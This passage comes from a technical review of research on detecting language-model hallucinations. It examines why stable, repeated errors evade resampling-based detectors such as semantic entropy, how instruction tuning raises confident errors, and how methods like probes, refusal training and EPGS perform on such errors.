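Tan and colleagues also counted both kinds of error in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Varying errors became much rarer as model size increased. Repeated errors stayed about level or rose slightly, so they made up a growing share of the remaining errors, a result that does not follow from the definition alone.

There are at least two possible explanations. Larger models may keep the same misconceptions while they learn the facts they used to guess at. Alternatively, their output distributions may be more concentrated, so that some errors that would vary in a small model pass the fifteen-sample test. The count depends on the sampling settings. In tests on Mistral models, *HACK* (2025) found more hallucinations with low semantic entropy at temperature 0.5 than at 1. Repeating the size comparison at several temperatures would help separate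 the two explanations, although a user who samples at 0.5 faces the same problem under either.

Results on unselected errors support the same conclusion. In *DECK*, Chauhan (2026) tested fifteen detection scores on three models, using five samples per question at temperature 1. On TriviaQA, the best score based on agreement between samples had an AUROC of 0.81 for Llama-3-8B, which got 59 per cent of the questions right. For GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which got 80 and 83 per cent right, the best such score had an AUROC of about 0.65. Judgements by other language models and scores based on token probability also did worse on the two stronger models.

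We would expect this if better models mainly stop making the errors that are easy to detect. Marking mistakes could also contribute. Chauhan marked an answer right only if it contained the reference answer as a string, so a right answer worded differently would be marked wrong. Such answers make up a larger share of a model's apparent errors when it makes few real ones.

### Questions that invite misconceptions

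TruthfulQA tests detectors on material where we would expect learned falsehoods, but it does not select errors for stability. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared detectors on the benchmark's 817 questions, each with right and wrong answers. Across four models, semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.55 and 0.60, and linear probes scored between 0.80 and 0.94. For Qwen2-7B, the strongest of the four, the figures were 0.58 and 0.94.

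The two methods were tested on different tasks, however. Semantic entropy used the model's own answers. To train and test the probes, Cho and colleagues gave the model a question with an answer already written in and recorded its activations at the last token. They put all the answers to a given question in either the training data or the test data, so a probe could not succeed by remembering the question. The high scores show that the activations differ between a misconception and the truth when someone else supplies both. Cho and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether a probe would flag a misconception that the model produces itself.

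Internal and output-based methods performed about equally well on ordinary questions. With Qwen2-7B, P(True) scored between 0.93 and 0.95 on SciQ and two other standard datasets. A simple internal detector, which compares an activation with the average activations for right and wrong answers, scored between 0.91 and 0.97. On TruthfulQA, P(True) fell to 0.48, while the internal detector still scored 0.93. P(True) depends on which answer the model prefers, as semantic entropy does, although it is not a perturbation check. On TruthfulQA, the preferred answer is often a popular falsehood. This pattern is consistent with errors caused by learned priors, although nobody traced these errors to the training text.

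### The effect of instruction tuning

The further training that turns base models into chatbots can raise a model's confidence in an answer without making the answer better. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five base models of 7 to 14 billion parameters with versions tuned to follow instructions. The models answered 22,267 questions from TriviaQA and PopQA, whose questions are about people, places and works of known popularity. The paper measured confidence as the geometric mean of an answer's token probabilities, and counted an error as confident if this was at least 0.95. Each base model made between 38 and 104 confident errors, while each tuned model made between 560 and 2,061.

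They then drew ten samples for each of 1,000 confident errors by two tuned models. The table shows how often the same wrong name came back and, for Mistral-7B, how well agreement between samples separated wrong answers from right ones.

| Temperature | Mistral-7B repeats the error | Qwen3-8B repeats the error | Mistral-7B gives the right answer | AUROC of agreement, Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
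| 0.2 | 94.2% | 96.1% | 1.2% | 0.512 |
| 0.5 | 82.6% | 86.8% | 3.8% | 0.528 |
| 0.7 | 68.4% | 72.3% | 7.1% | 0.535 |
| 1.0 | 44.1% | 49.5% | 12.4% | 0.548 |

The paper describes its repetition figures as a share of errors in one place and a share of samples in another, which would give different counts of fully stable errors. Either way, a higher temperature makes the errors vary much more but barely improves detection, presumably because right answers also begin to vary. Selecting only confident errors also favours stable ones, so some of the repetition results from the selection, as it did for Tan and colleagues.

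Huang and colleagues report that semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.78 on base models and 0.51 on tuned ones. It is unclear whether these figures cover all answers or only the confident ones. The 0.51 cannot hold for tuned models in general, because in *Small Updates, Big Doubts* (2026) semantic entropy scored 0.82 or 0.83 on TriviaQA with the instruction-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, at temperatures from 0.6 to 1. Light further fine-tuning raised the score to between 0.85 and 0.88, so additional training doesn't always make errors harder to detect.

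Better evidence for the effect of tuning comes from Tülu 3, a version of Llama-3.1-8B whose developers published the intermediate stages of its training. The first stage trains the model to imitate example responses. The second, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains it to favour preferred responses over rejected ones, and the third rewards answers that a program can verify. Answer length hardly changed between stages, so it cannot explain the rise in confidence.

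| Stage | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Share of confident answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.49% | 0.28% | 4% |
| After example responses | 13.25% | 1.16% | 8% |
| After preference training | 21.29% | 2.79% | 12% |
| After verified rewards | 24.62% | 3.83% | 13% |

Much of the change is a general rise in confidence, since confident right answers became almost four times as common. But confident errors grew faster, so a confident answer from the final model was about three times as likely to be wrong as one from the base model.

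Huang and colleagues explain the second stage through its training objective. Let Δ be the amount by which training has increased the log-odds of the preferred response over the rejected one. The loss for one pair of responses is

loss = −ln σ(βΔ)

where σ is the logistic function and β a positive constant. The loss keeps falling as Δ grows, without ever reaching a minimum. Training therefore has a reason to keep widening the margin, even when the responses concern a fact the model never learned.

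To test this, they trained Mistral-7B with and without a cap on Δ. After one pass through the preference data, the model trained with the cap made almost as many confident errors (1,591) as the one trained without it (1,630). After eight passes, the counts were 1,559 with the cap and 2,409 without. The cap seems to prevent confident errors mainly when training runs much longer than one pass.

The size of the tuning effect is less certain than its direction, because the paper's tables conflict. In one, tuning lowers Mistral-7B's accuracy from 52.3 to 41.6 per cent, and in another it raises accuracy on both datasets. In both tables, confident errors increase about tenfold or more. When Huang and colleagues removed the chat format from the prompts, the tuned Llama-3-8B's confident errors fell from 637 to 108, compared with 18 for the base model.

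### Results on GPT-5.4

In *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) tested four models, the most recent being OpenAI's GPT-5.4. They used seven datasets of 30 to 200 questions and did not limit the test to errors the model repeats. They usually drew ten samples at temperature 1. The table gives the AUROC of three methods on GPT-5.4: semantic entropy; a graded measure of how similar the samples are, without sorting them into groups; and a score based on token probabilities across all the samples.

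| Dataset | Semantic entropy | Graded similarity | Token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance and law knowledge | 0.507 | 0.538 | 0.721 |
| Ambiguous questions | 0.623 | 0.629 | 0.630 |
| Financial summaries | 0.492 | 0.750 | 0.560 |
| Multi-step questions | 0.624 | 0.668 | 0.709 |
| Reading comprehension | 0.481 | 0.549 | 0.745 |
| Long regulatory filings | 0.620 | 0.620 | 0.685 |
| Handwritten cheques | 0.500 | 0.774 | 0.812 |

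Semantic entropy was close to guessing on four of the seven. Results from the graded measure suggest that the model was not always repeating itself exactly. On the financial summaries and the cheques, the graded measure picked up differences between samples that helped to identify errors, which semantic entropy had lost by grouping the answers. Pawar and colleagues put two answers in the same group when their embeddings were similar enough, so two summaries that differed in one company name could easily count as the same answer. On the finance questions and reading comprehension, the graded measure added little, so the errors there may have been stable.

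In their tests, the share of wrong answers whose samples all fell into one group ranged from 39 per cent on the ambiguous questions to 99 per cent on the financial summaries. Token probabilities helped catch some of these errors, but between 21 and 56 per cent of them, depending on the dataset, looked less uncertain than the median right answer. The ranking of the methods is uncertain because each dataset had so few questions.

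### Repeated answers where the model lacks knowledge

A model that keeps giving the same wrong answer has not necessarily learned that answer firmly. Chauhan tested the three models on 500 questions from SelfAware, a dataset that includes questions with no known answer. A model could be right only by declining to answer or expressing doubt. Llama-3-8B did neither on 93 per cent of the questions, GPT-4o on 91 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 88 per cent.

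For Llama-3-8B, about 65 per cent of responses counted as consistent across samples, and nearly all of those also had high token probabilities. The best of the fifteen detection scores reached an AUROC of only 0.59. For GPT-4o, thirteen of the fifteen had an AUROC below 0.5, and P(True) had one of 0.33. These questions have no known answer, so the models are very unlikely to be repeating a well-established false one, although they may have learned to answer any question they are asked.

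Some of these numbers may be unreliable. The consistency measure Chauhan used to classify the GPT-4o and Gemini responses had the same value for every question, so only the Llama figure measures how often a model repeated itself. Chauhan's program recognised doubt by searching for phrases such as "I don't know", so it would have marked a reply as a fabrication if the reply explained in other words why the question has no answer. Each model also gave only 36 to 60 right responses, so the AUROCs have wide margins of error.

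Chauhan also found a weak internal signal. A probe trained on TriviaQA scored 0.44 on these questions at Llama's last layer and 0.63 at layer 8. Of the four layers tested, only layer 8 had a score that differed significantly from chance after correction for multiple comparisons.

A model might settle on one answer about an obscure person without knowing the fact. On 115 PopQA questions about rarely viewed subjects, 30 per cent of GPT-4o's answers and 31 per cent of Gemini's were both consistent and confident. These shares include right answers, so they overstate the number of stable errors. Chauhan suggests that when asked for an unfamiliar person's occupation, the model sometimes repeats a common answer to that type of question, such as "politician". If so, the answer comes from a general association, as it may have done in the Adve case, and training need not have linked this person with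 politics. The explanation is plausible, but Chauhan did not test it by changing the training data or the form of the question.

### Rewording instead of resampling

Rewording the question might change a wrong answer that resampling does not. The multiple-choice tests by Ganesh and colleagues isolate the effect of the prompt because the model always picked the option with the highest length-adjusted probability, without random sampling. With GPT-NeoX-20B, an early open model, the choice changed between prompt variants on 52 per cent of the Med-HALT questions, although overall accuracy moved by less than half a percentage point. On TruthfulQA, the choice changed on only 23 per cent of questions.

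These figures put a lower limit on the number of stable errors. On TruthfulQA, GPT-NeoX gave the same choice under every variant on 77 per cent of questions, and its average accuracy was 20 per cent. It can have answered at most 20 per cent of the questions correctly every time, so it answered at least 57 per cent wrongly every time, which is at least 71 per cent of its errors. The same calculation for Med-HALT gives at least 26 per cent. Rewording can therefore reveal many errors on one kind of material but miss most of them on another.

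In a medical case study, *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) found that higher consistency across related prompts was associated with greater vulnerability to mistakes that clinicians had confirmed, even after controlling for benchmark performance. This association does not establish what caused the mistakes.

A paraphrase check can also raise a false alarm, because rewording a question can change a model's right answer to a wrong one. Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-R1*, trained two models to write paraphrases that keep a question's meaning but cause other models to answer it wrongly. They tested each target model on questions it had originally answered correctly. Given one paraphrase from the smaller generator, GPT-5 answered 4.5 to 9.8 per cent of these questions wrongly. Given five, it answered at least one wrongly for 12 to 25 per cent of the questions. For Qwen2.5-3B,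 the ranges were 30 to 32 per cent and 71 to 83 per cent.

Ordinary paraphrases should cause fewer failures, since Yu and colleagues optimised theirs to cause them. A language model also judged whether each paraphrase kept the meaning, and it may have been wrong about some of those that caused failures. The experiment covers only questions the model first got right, so it measures false alarms, not how many wrong answers a paraphrase would catch. These studies don't show how many of the wrong answers a model repeats when resampled would change under an ordinary paraphrase that kept the meaning.

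### What a perfect check would leave behind

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong, and 40 of the wrong ones are stable. If a check catches all 60 unstable errors and never flags a right answer, it accepts 940 answers, of which 40 (4.3 per cent) are wrong. That is less than half the original error rate of 10 per cent, a worthwhile improvement in many settings, but repeating the same check will not lower it further.

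Now suppose a better model makes only 50 errors in 1,000 answers, but the same 40 stable ones remain, in line with the trend that Tan and colleagues found. The check accepts 990 answers, of which 4.0 per cent are wrong, compared with 5 per cent without the check. The model makes half as many errors as before, but the answers that pass the check are hardly more reliable, and the check lowers the error rate by much less.

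False alarms slightly raise the error rate among accepted answers. If the check on the first model also withholds a tenth of the 900 right answers, it accepts 850 answers, of which 40, or 4.7 per cent, are wrong. A tester might accept those false alarms to use a harsher perturbation that also catches some stable errors. Catching 4 of the 40 only brings the rate back to 4.3 per cent, because the check removes the same proportion of stable errors as of right answers. Catching 10 would lower it to 3.6 per cent.

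## Does a stronger misleading association in training make errors harder to detect?

The detectors in the last section did worst on errors that models repeat, but nobody knew how strongly training had favoured those wrong answers. Even with a model's entire training text, it would be hard to say how much each sentence contributed to one answer. The effect of strength is also hard to isolate, because topics with strong associations are usually ones that many people write about, so the model will know more true facts about them as well. Wang and colleagues avoided both problems by planting a link between surnames and facts and changing only its strength.

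### Planting a link between surnames and facts

They invented 20,000 people, each with a first name, a middle name, a surname and six attributes: date of birth, birth city, university, field of study, employer and the employer's city. With probability ρ, an attribute takes the value associated with the person's surname. Otherwise, a program picks a value at random from all the possible ones, which can also turn out to be the surname's value. With 100 possible cities and ρ = 0.9, a person has the surname's city with probability 0.9 + 0.1/100, or 90.1 per cent. Every training sentence is true of the invented person it describes, so the models have no falsehoods to copy.

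Wang and colleagues trained small GPT-2-style models from scratch on 10,000 of these people, with 50 differently worded descriptions of each. They then taught the models to answer questions, using 30 question-and-answer pairs for each of 5,000 people. To test the detectors, they asked the models for the birthplaces of 2,000 people from the training text and of strangers created by changing those people's middle names. A stranger keeps the surname, so the planted link still suggests a city. The detectors had to separate answers about known people from answers about strangers.

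The experiment used five detectors. Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities. Logit entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, and window entropy does the same within a short stretch of text. An attention score summarises the pattern of the model's attention heads, and a linear probe takes the model's activations as input. None of the five is a perturbation check, because each uses a single, unperturbed run.

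Some of these detectors worked well at ρ = 0, but the AUROC of all five fell as ρ rose, and most did poorly at ρ = 0.9. Their accuracy also fell, as did the share of strangers they caught when allowed to flag at most 5 per cent of known people. As ρ rose, the models' answers about strangers matched the surname's value more often, which is evidence that the planted link produced those answers. This experiment is much better evidence of cause than the Wikipedia counts in the Adve case, because Wang and colleagues set the strength of the link themselves.

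They repeated the test with SmolLM2-1.7B, an open model already trained on ordinary text. They continued its training on a mixture of web pages and the invented descriptions, which another model had rewritten in more natural prose. The strangers were new people, not variants of known ones. The detectors again did badly at high ρ, so the effect doesn't depend on confusing near-identical names or on training a model only on templates.

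### Guesses that are usually right

The experiment counts every answer about a stranger as a hallucination because the model has no information about that person. But if the stranger came from the same population as everyone else, the city associated with their surname would usually be correct at high ρ. The detectors therefore failed to flag guesses, which is different from failing to flag false answers. The guess would be a prior-rooted error only for strangers who don't fit the pattern.

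A calculation shows how the strength of the association affects detection. Suppose there are 100 cities and the model is perfectly calibrated, giving the surname's city exactly the probability that ρ implies. Suppose also that it always repeats the same answer for any given person it learned about in training. The last column below shows how well disagreement among ten samples would separate these people from those it did not learn about.

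| ρ | Chance that the surname's city is wrong | Chance that ten samples all name it | AUROC of disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | about 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 49.5% | 0.1% | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 9.9% | 35% | 0.82 |
| 0.99 | 1.0% | 91% | 0.55 |

A stronger association makes wrong guesses rarer but harder to detect. Resampling would still work fairly well at ρ = 0.9 and would fail only when the association is almost perfect. Wang and colleagues did not run resampling in this experiment, so this is a prediction for an ideal model.

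Their own detectors did worse than they would have on such a model. A detector that reads probabilities could distinguish a probability of 0.90 for a stranger from one of nearly 1 for a known person, yet perplexity became much worse at detecting errors as ρ approached 0.9. The models probably assigned higher probabilities to answers about strangers than ρ justified, or lower probabilities to answers about known people than 50 descriptions should have produced. Either would make errors harder to detect than the association alone would.

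In a further experiment, Wang and colleagues linked the wording of a question to the attribute it asked about, instead of linking surnames to answers. Perplexity's AUROC started close to 1 and fell sharply as this link grew stronger, and most of the other detectors also declined. Paraphrasing the question removes a wording cue, but any faithful paraphrase keeps the person's surname. A paraphrase check might therefore expose guesses based on wording but miss those based on surnames, though they did not test this.

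### Teaching a model to say "I don't know"

Refusal training tries to prevent these guesses rather than detect them. Wang and colleagues added questions about unseen people to the question-answering stage, always with the answer "I don't know". The names of unseen and known people followed the same distribution, so a model could not succeed by refusing unusual names. The researchers then tested each model on 5,000 known people and 5,000 unknown ones.

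As ρ rose, the models refused fewer questions about unknown people and answered fewer questions about known people correctly. Almost all the lost accuracy came from the models answering "I don't know" about people whose details they had been trained on 50 times. A general change in willingness to answer would have moved the refusal rate in the same direction for both groups. The rates moved in opposite directions, which suggests that the models were losing the ability to tell the groups apart.

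Models that had learned to refuse questions about some attributes of unknown people also did not get better at refusing questions about other attributes. This was true even at ρ = 0, so it is a weakness of the training method in this setting, not an effect of the planted link.

Wang and colleagues describe errors of this kind as "immune to model scaling". In the refusal experiment, models with 100 million to 1 billion parameters all performed worse as ρ rose, and the larger ones did no better. These are small models by current standards, so the result may not hold for a model hundreds of times larger, which could memorise far more of the individuals who break a pattern.

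### Real models and Wikipedia counts

Researchers can't set ρ for a model that is already trained, so Wang and colleagues tested real models using the Wikipedia overlap from the Adve case, which is the number of articles that mention both terms divided by the number that mention either. They asked GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B each question ten times, drawing the questions from SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. They then computed the overlap between each model's most common answer and the names and terms in the question, and sorted the questions into five groups by overlap.

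Consistency, the share of the ten runs that gave the most common answer, rose with overlap. So did the models' ratings of their own confidence on a scale from 1 to 5. The five single-run detectors were tested on GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, and the AUROC of each fell as overlap rose. In the group with the highest overlap, most detectors were barely better than guessing.

The study's only perturbation check is consistency over ten runs, and the evidence about it is indirect. The consistency averages seem to cover all the answers in a group, right and wrong, and higher consistency would not hurt detection if it came mainly from right answers. Showing that the check fails would require its AUROC in each group, which Wang and colleagues report only for the other detectors.

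Overlap is also weaker evidence of cause than ρ. Questions with high overlap may differ from the rest in subject, difficulty or the number of plausible answers, and any of these could affect detection. True answers also tend to share articles with the question, so high overlap doesn't necessarily reflect a misleading association. Overlap depends on the answer the model gave as well, and models may give different types of answer at high and low confidence.

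The overlap formula can be a poor measure of how often a model has seen two names together. If two names each appear only in the same single Wikipedia article, their overlap is 1, the highest possible value. Two names that appear together in 5,000 articles, out of 100,000 that mention either, have an overlap of only 0.05, even though a model has seen them together far more often. The results on real models are consistent with strong associations hiding errors, but the evidence that they cause this comes from the surname experiment.

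### A theorem about confident guesses

Wang and colleagues also prove that the problem arises in a simple mathematical model. Each question is a random point on a sphere, and each answer is a label, +1 or −1. In one region the label is +1 with probability 0.99, and in another it is −1 with probability 0.99. These regions represent associations such as the one between surnames and birthplaces. Elsewhere the label is a fair coin toss, so a learner can only memorise it. The average label, f*(x), is 0.98 in the first region, −0.98 in the second and 0 where labels are random, and it changes continuously across narrow strips between the regions. They reuse ρ for the share of the sphere in which labels follow position.

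The learner is kernel regression, which predicts the label of a new point from the labels of similar training points:

f(x) = k(x, X)(K + λN·I)⁻¹Y

Here X is the set of N training points and Y their labels. The vector k(x, X) lists the similarity of x to each training point, the matrix K holds the similarities among the training points, and I is the identity matrix. The constant λ penalises complicated predictions. When λ is 0, the prediction passes exactly through every training label. The detector treats |f(x)| as confidence and flags x as a hallucination if |f(x)| is below a threshold τ. An ideal detector would accept the training points and flag guesses about unseen ones.

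The proofs cover three versions of the learner. The table gives the confidence that each one approaches as the training set grows.

| Version | Training points | Unseen points where labels follow position | Unseen points in the noisy region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalised (λ > 0) | 0.98 or 0, depending on the region | 0.98 | 0 |
| Similarity limited to tiny neighbourhoods | clearly above 0 | 0 | 0 |
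| Exact fit that still generalises | 1 | 0.98 | 0 |

The penalised learner gives seen and unseen points in the same region the same confidence, so the detector can't separate them in any region. The detector works when the learner uses tiny neighbourhoods, since almost every unseen point then gets a confidence of exactly 0. But that learner can't generalise, because it has only memorised its data and predicts nothing about new points, even where the pattern is nearly perfect.

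The main theorem concerns the last version, which memorises every label and also predicts well elsewhere, a combination known as benign overfitting. Wang and colleagues assume that similarity depends only on the difference between two points, that f* is smooth enough for the kernel to represent, and that K is invertible, which rules out duplicate points. They also need one of two special conditions. Either the number of dimensions grows with the data at a suitable rate, or the kernel is a smooth function with a small, very narrow spike added. Then, for most points where labels follow position,

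|f(x)| ≥ 0.98 − C·N^(−α)/δ

where C and α are positive constants and δ is the share of points for which the bound may fail. For any threshold below 0.98, the detector will eventually accept nearly all unseen points in these regions. In the noisy region it works as intended.

The proof relies on earlier results showing that the average squared gap between f and f* shrinks as N grows, so fewer points can have a large gap. If the average squared gap is 0.001, for example, at most 5 per cent of points can have a squared gap above 0.02. This step does not depend on kernels. Any predictor that comes close to f* on unseen points must be confident wherever f* is far from 0. The kernel theory is needed to show that a learner can come this close to f* and also memorise its training data.

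However, the theorem covers only thresholds below 0.98. The learner that fits exactly has a confidence of 1 at training points and about 0.98 at unseen ones, so a threshold of 0.99 would separate them. In practice, few detectors could exploit such a small gap, but the gap is small only because the association holds 99 per cent of the time. At 90 per cent, f* would be 0.8 and the gap would be much wider. As in the surname calculation, detection becomes hard in principle only when the association is nearly perfect.

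The theorem also counts any answer about an unseen point as a hallucination, even though 99 per cent of the confident guesses in these regions are right. It therefore explains why confidence doesn't distinguish memory from inference. A simpler fact explains why the wrong 1 per cent can't be picked out: the learner has no information that separates them from their neighbours.

Wang and colleagues extend the result to language models using theory in which extremely wide neural networks, trained on squared error, behave like kernel regression. Real language models have limited width, learn new features as they train, use a different loss, and are not guaranteed to meet either special condition. In a test on ordinary small networks, the AUROC of confidence fell as the share of the sphere with predictable labels grew. I think the theorem clearly explains how the problem can arise, but I would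 not use it to predict how often a particular chatbot will be confidently wrong.

The spiked kernel has a further implication for perturbation checks that Wang and colleagues don't discuss. When a training point's label is an exception to the pattern around it, the learner stores that exception in a very narrow spike, so a small shift of the input changes the prediction to the common label. At an unseen point nearby, a small shift barely changes the prediction. A check that treats sensitivity as a sign of error would therefore flag the memorised exception, even though it is correct, and pass the prediction at the unseen point whether it is right or wrong.

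### Errors that depend on the subject of the question

The surname experiment concerns people the model has never read about. Models also make mistakes about famous people by relying on associations with the specific person. *Large Language Models Do NOT Really Know What They Don't Know* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that says Barack Obama was born in Chicago. Text about Obama often mentions Chicago, where he worked, but he was born in Honolulu.

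They treat Chicago as the right answer to their companion example, a prompt about where Obama studied. Obama taught in Chicago but studied elsewhere, so the same association seems to have misled them.

They asked Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B for the father, mother, spouse or date of birth of people listed in Wikidata, a public database of facts. To test whether a wrong answer depended on the person named, they blocked the model's attention to the name and measured how far its output distribution moved. They called an error associated if the distribution moved further than the average for right answers, and unassociated otherwise. Of Llama's 8,787 errors, 1,406 (16 per cent) were associated.

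Associated errors were concentrated in answers about well-known people. Cheang and colleagues sorted the subjects into three groups by Wikipedia page views. In the least-viewed group, about 1 per cent of all answers were associated errors and 94 per cent were unassociated errors.

For the most popular group, the figures were 14 and 34 per cent, so almost three in ten errors about famous people were associated ones.

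The revised version of *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) reports these AUROCs for Llama. Each test set contained correct answers and one kind of error.

| Detector | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Probe on the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Token probability | 0.49 | 0.86 |
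| Popularity of the person | 0.48 | 0.87 |
| Agreement among five samples | 0.62 | 0.84 |

Agreement among samples is the only perturbation check in the table. It did much worse on associated errors, as the surname experiment suggested it would, but it stayed above chance and beat token probability. Mistral's agreement scores were similar, at 0.62 for associated errors and 0.84 for the others. Tan and colleagues found scores nearer 0.5 because they selected errors that were repeated, whereas Cheang and colleagues selected errors that depended on the name.

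Their selection also tends to fill the associated group with confident errors, which explains part of the poor result for token probability. Blocking a model's attention can cause a large change when the model puts nearly all its probability on one name, but when the probability is spread over many names, blocking may produce another wide spread and only a small measured change. The label also establishes only that an answer depends on the name. It does not identify the training text behind the association, whereas a planted link does.

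The high scores for unassociated errors also call for caution. The person's popularity alone, without the model's answer, predicts these errors with a score of 0.87, so a detector could do well here by recognising obscure names. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction* argues that such cues in the question account for part of the detector performance reported in earlier work.

The probes could still partly distinguish associated errors from right answers. At an intermediate threshold, the last-token probe caught 60 per cent of associated errors while flagging 32 per cent of right answers. For unassociated errors, it caught 87 per cent while flagging under 8 per cent of right answers. The conclusion in the paper's first version was that associated errors leave "no internal cues". This was changed to "limited" cues in the revision, which fits an AUROC of 0.69 better.

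### Why refusal carries over to only one kind of error

Cheang and colleagues explain the difference by tracing information through the network. When a model recalls a fact, its early layers build a representation of the person, its middle layers carry that information to the last token of the prompt, and its late layers turn it into an answer. Associated errors follow the same route. In unassociated errors, little information about the person reaches the last token, so the activations there mostly reflect the form of the question and resemble one another. At layer 25 of Llama, the average cosine similarity between these activations (1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones) was about 0.5, compared with 0.2 for both right answers and associated errors.

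This matters for refusal training because a model can more easily learn to say "I don't know" in response to similar activations than to scattered ones. To test this, the researchers trained Llama to refuse 1,000 questions that had produced unassociated errors and to keep its answers to 1,000 it had got right. On new questions, it refused 82 per cent of those that had produced unassociated errors, but only 28 per cent of those that had produced associated ones. It also refused 29.5 per cent of the questions it had originally answered correctly, so for associated errors the training was no better than refusing at random.

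Training on associated errors did not solve the problem. The trained model refused only 33 per cent of new questions that had led to associated errors, and 23.5 per cent of those that had led to unassociated errors. Cheang and colleagues attribute this to the activations being so varied that they share no feature the model could learn from. They used a light form of fine-tuning, with a single pass through the data, so longer training might achieve more.

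Hanning Zhang and colleagues (2024) had earlier reported a more encouraging result in *R-Tuning*, where refusal was a "meta-skill" that carried over to other tasks. Both findings could hold if most errors on the unknown questions in those tasks were unassociated, as 84 per cent of Llama's errors were here. A model could then become much better at refusing overall and still answer confidently when it associates a familiar name with the wrong fact.

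## Can disturbing a model's internals expose an error its output hides?

When asked for the world's first teletext service, Llama-3-8B answered Oracle instead of the correct answer, Ceefax. Liew and colleagues call such errors stubborn because the model repeats the same answer when sampled again. Noise that leaves an answer unchanged may still change something else inside the network. Their method, Embedding-Perturbed Gradient Sensitivity (EPGS), published at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, looks for such a change. It gave the Oracle answer a score of 87, while the three right answers they show from the same test scored between 4 and 20.

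### Flat facts and sharp errors

Formally, Liew and colleagues call a wrong answer stubborn if

average of KL( P(· | x) ‖ P(· | x + ε) ) ≤ δ

Here x is the embedded question, ε is random noise drawn from a small ball and δ is a small threshold. The KL divergence measures how much two distributions differ, and is 0 when they are identical. With two possible answers, if the first one's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.98, the divergence is 0.003, while a fall to 0.6 gives 0.46.

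Well-learned facts meet the same condition, so the output distribution can't separate them from stubborn errors. They hypothesise that the two differ in how much the loss, which is the negative log-probability the model gives to its own answer, rises when the model's weights change slightly. Many parts of the network support a fact that appeared in many contexts, so a small change to the weights hardly affects its loss. A stubborn error comes from a few sparse or noisy patterns that the model memorised, so its loss may be just as low but rises steeply with the same change.

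The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, measures steepness mathematically. Its largest eigenvalue, λ_max, is the curvature in the most sharply curved direction. In one dimension, the gradient at a distance of 0.1 from the bottom of a valley is 0.1 if the curvature is 1, and 5 if the curvature is 50.

An older objection to such measures is that rescaling a network's weights can often change the curvature while leaving every output the same. Liew and colleagues reply that they compare answers within one fixed network. This removes most of the difficulty, but a rescaling that flattens one layer and sharpens the next could still change which of two answers looks sharper.

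### From noise on the question to curvature

Calculating the Hessian of a large model for every answer would take far too much compute, so Liew and colleagues instead add noise to the question's embeddings. They argue that this has nearly the same effect as a small change to the weights.

Their Lemma 3.3 works as follows. Let h be the hidden state (the list of numbers that one layer passes to the next) that enters the last block of the network. Noise on the question changes it to h + Δh, so a weight matrix W in that block now produces W(h + Δh). The same output would result from leaving h alone and changing the weights by

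ΔW = W Δh hᵀ / ‖h‖²

because ΔW multiplied by h is exactly WΔh. The equivalence is exact for one matrix and approximate for the whole block.

Theorem 3.4 then assumes that the weights lie at the bottom of the valley for this answer, where the gradient is zero. If ν is the change in weights that matches the noise, a Taylor expansion gives a gradient of about Hν under noise, where H is the Hessian, and so

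‖gradient under noise‖ ≲ λ_max · ‖ν‖

The theorem gives only an upper limit on the gradient, so a flat valley guarantees a small gradient, but a sharp valley can have a small one too. If the curvature is 50 in one direction and 1 in another, a shift of 0.1 in the second direction produces a gradient of only 0.1. The argument works only if the noise pushes the weights in a high-curvature direction, which the theorem doesn't show.

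There is also a gap between the lemma and the theorem, because the lemma matches the outputs of two networks while the theorem is about their gradients. The gradient for W is e hᵀ, where e is the derivative of the loss with respect to the output of W and h is the hidden state. Noise on the question changes h, but a change of weights does not, so the two gradients differ by eΔhᵀ. This difference is negligible for small noise near the bottom of the valley, but larger noise can change the gradient's direction by moving the hidden state, even where the loss has no curvature.

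### How EPGS scores an answer

EPGS takes the model's answer, uses a separate program to find the name or other entity in it, and computes the loss on those tokens only. It then computes the gradient for the weights of the last block twice, once with the original embeddings and once with noise added. The score is

S = ‖g_clean‖ · (1 − cos(g_clean, g_noisy))

An answer scores high when its clean gradient is large and noise changes the gradient's direction.

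The theorem doesn't explain why the score can work in practice. It assumes the clean gradient is zero, in which case S would be zero for every answer, true or false. The score can still work because a real model's weights are a compromise between a vast number of training examples, so the gradient for any one answer is rarely exactly zero.

### Results on stubborn errors

To collect stubborn errors, Liew and colleagues drew five answers to each question at temperature 1 and kept the questions on which the model was highly consistent. The table shows AUROCs on these questions. The middle column gives the best of the five other baselines, which varies by row.

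| Model and dataset | Semantic entropy | Best other baseline | EPGS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, TriviaQA | 0.687 | 0.680 | 0.698 |
| Llama-2-7B, SQuAD | 0.584 | 0.622 | 0.737 |
| Llama-2-7B, Natural Questions | 0.612 | 0.675 | 0.702 |
| Llama-3-8B, TriviaQA | 0.663 | 0.695 | 0.719 |
| Llama-3-8B, SQuAD | 0.592 | 0.664 | 0.782 |
| Llama-3-8B, Natural Questions | 0.715 | 0.761 | 0.766 |

EPGS is ahead in every row, but its large gains are on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles. On TriviaQA, its gain over semantic entropy is about 0.01 for Llama-2 and 0.06 for Llama-3. Stability also makes errors harder for EPGS to detect. When the test moved from all TriviaQA questions to the consistent ones, its AUROC for Llama-3 fell from 0.813 to 0.719, a larger drop than that of semantic entropy, which fell from 0.708 to 0.663.

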